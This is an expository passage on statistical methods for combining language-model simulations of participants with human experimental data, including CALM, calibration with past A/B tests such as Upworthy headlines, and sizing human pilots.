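The comparison of methods used two experiments, each with 600 people, that tested opt-in against opt-out wording. GPT-5.4 simulated every participant from a profile of about 127,000 characters. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

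| Method | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 4.4 (4.0) | 24.7 (4.0) |
| Simulation supplies each person's missing answer | −27.8 (2.9) | −19.6 (3.7) |
| Full correction | 7.2 (4.7) | 26.9 (4.1) |
| Regression that includes the predictions | 4.4 (4.0) | 24.7 (3.7) |

In the second row, the researchers compared each person's real answer with the model's prediction of that person's answer under the other wording. This is the most direct way to use a learned model as a source of Y(0), but both estimates are badly wrong. They also have smaller standard errors than the human results, so they look more reliable. The regression kept the human estimates and made one of them slightly more precise.

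The savings have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Better models should help, but people's answers are partly unpredictable, which limits the gain from any model.

A more elaborate method is CALM, which stands for Causal Analysis leveraging Language Models. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, designed it for trials that record free text, such as open-ended survey answers. It works in four steps:

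- A language model reads each participant's text and predicts the outcome under each condition. It may see a few examples from the trial, in which case the researchers repeat the prediction with different random examples and average the results.
- The researchers subtract the part of each prediction that they could have made from recorded traits such as age. What remains averages zero for every kind of person.
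- They weight the remainder by how well it tracks real outcomes, separately for each condition and kind of person.
- They add it to a standard estimate, with a plus sign for people outside a condition and a minus sign for people in it, if the chance of assignment is one half.

Because the sign is random, the addition averages zero, so a biased model does not bias the result. The separate weights are useful if a model predicts some people much better than others. Ruan and colleagues used CALM to reanalyse a trial of mobile apps for depression. They got narrower margins of error than with the usual methods and found an effect among Hispanic women that had not shown up with those methods. The effect needs to be confirmed in another trial, since searching through subgroups often turns up effects by chance. Arbour and colleagues argue that regression is enough for an overall average, and note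 that it is equivalent to a calibrated version of CALM.

### Correcting predictions for messages that nobody has tested

All of these methods require human answers to the message in question. A new message has no observed effect, so a verifier can't calculate the equivalent of the bracket (3 − 7). The verifier could borrow the correction from the old message in more than one way. If the model simulates an effect of 2 points for the new message, subtracting 4 as before gives −2, meaning the message lowers belief. Scaling by 3/7, which fits the old message equally well, gives about +0.9, meaning it raises belief. The trial of the old message provides no reason to prefer either correction.

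Persson and colleagues set out the conditions needed for a correction borrowed from past human data to work. They treat the simulated answer as a surrogate, much as a drug trial might use a blood test in place of patient survival. The researcher uses the past data to learn a calibration function, which gives the average human answer for each combination of traits and simulated answer. If people with a simulated rating of 50 give an average rating of 50, and those with a simulated rating of 60 give an average of 54, then a message that raises simulated ratings from 50 to 60 has an estimated effect of 4 points.

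This requires two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's traits and simulated answer, knowing which message she received does not help predict her real answer. It fails if a flattering message and a factual one both produce simulated ratings of 60, but people rate the claim at 58 after the flattery and 50 after the facts. Comparability means that the calibration function is the same for the new message as for the old ones. Together, these assumptions are weaker than requiring simulated and real answers to match, because the calibration can correct any constant exaggeration.

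Persson and colleagues tested the approach on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. They used 417 of these tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, and had GPT-4o-mini predict how often people would click on each. They averaged ten predictions per headline, because random variation in a single prediction shrinks the estimated effect.

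| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but were only 39% as large as the human effect. Persson and colleagues say the two flexible methods in the last rows close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance. But both estimates are still about a third too small, and the data are too noisy to show whether that shortfall is real. The effect is also on clicks rather than beliefs. These predictions were too small, whereas simulated survey experiments usually exaggerate effects, so a correction learned in one setting could make estimates worse in the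 other.

Headlines are also close to the easiest case, as Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* acknowledges. The calibration drew on thousands of past tests of short texts that closely resemble the new ones. The calibration also applies to only one model version and may become invalid when the provider updates the model.

Past data can show that the assumptions are wrong, but cannot confirm that they hold for a new message. Persson and colleagues propose checking whether calibrated predictions match average human answers in data not used for fitting. Linear calibration failed this check on the headlines, and the flexible methods passed. They also derive an upper limit on the error when new simulated answers differ from those in the calibration data. For a later set of headlines, the actual error was tiny, but the limit was 3.3 on a scale where no effect can exceed 1, which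 is too large to rule out any possible error.

A cautious rule would send a message to a human trial whenever past data don't support relying on the model. Schultzberg applied such a rule to 183 pairs of Upworthy headlines, using GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how informative each headline was. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. A headline could have skipped the trial only if its rating had improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to a trial. A verifier's filter should also require a trial when past data don't support relying on the model, even though the filter saves no money when the model is weak.

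Otherwise, the verifier has to run a small human pilot of the new message so that the bracketed term in the correction formula can be calculated again. Persson and colleagues choose the pilot's size by weighing the cost of each participant against the expected loss from a wrong decision. The best size grows with the number of users affected and with how far the message departs from earlier ones. If ratings have a standard deviation of 22, a pilot with 300 people in each of two groups has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is too wide to verify a 2-point limit, but narrow enough to distinguish an effect of 8 points from none.
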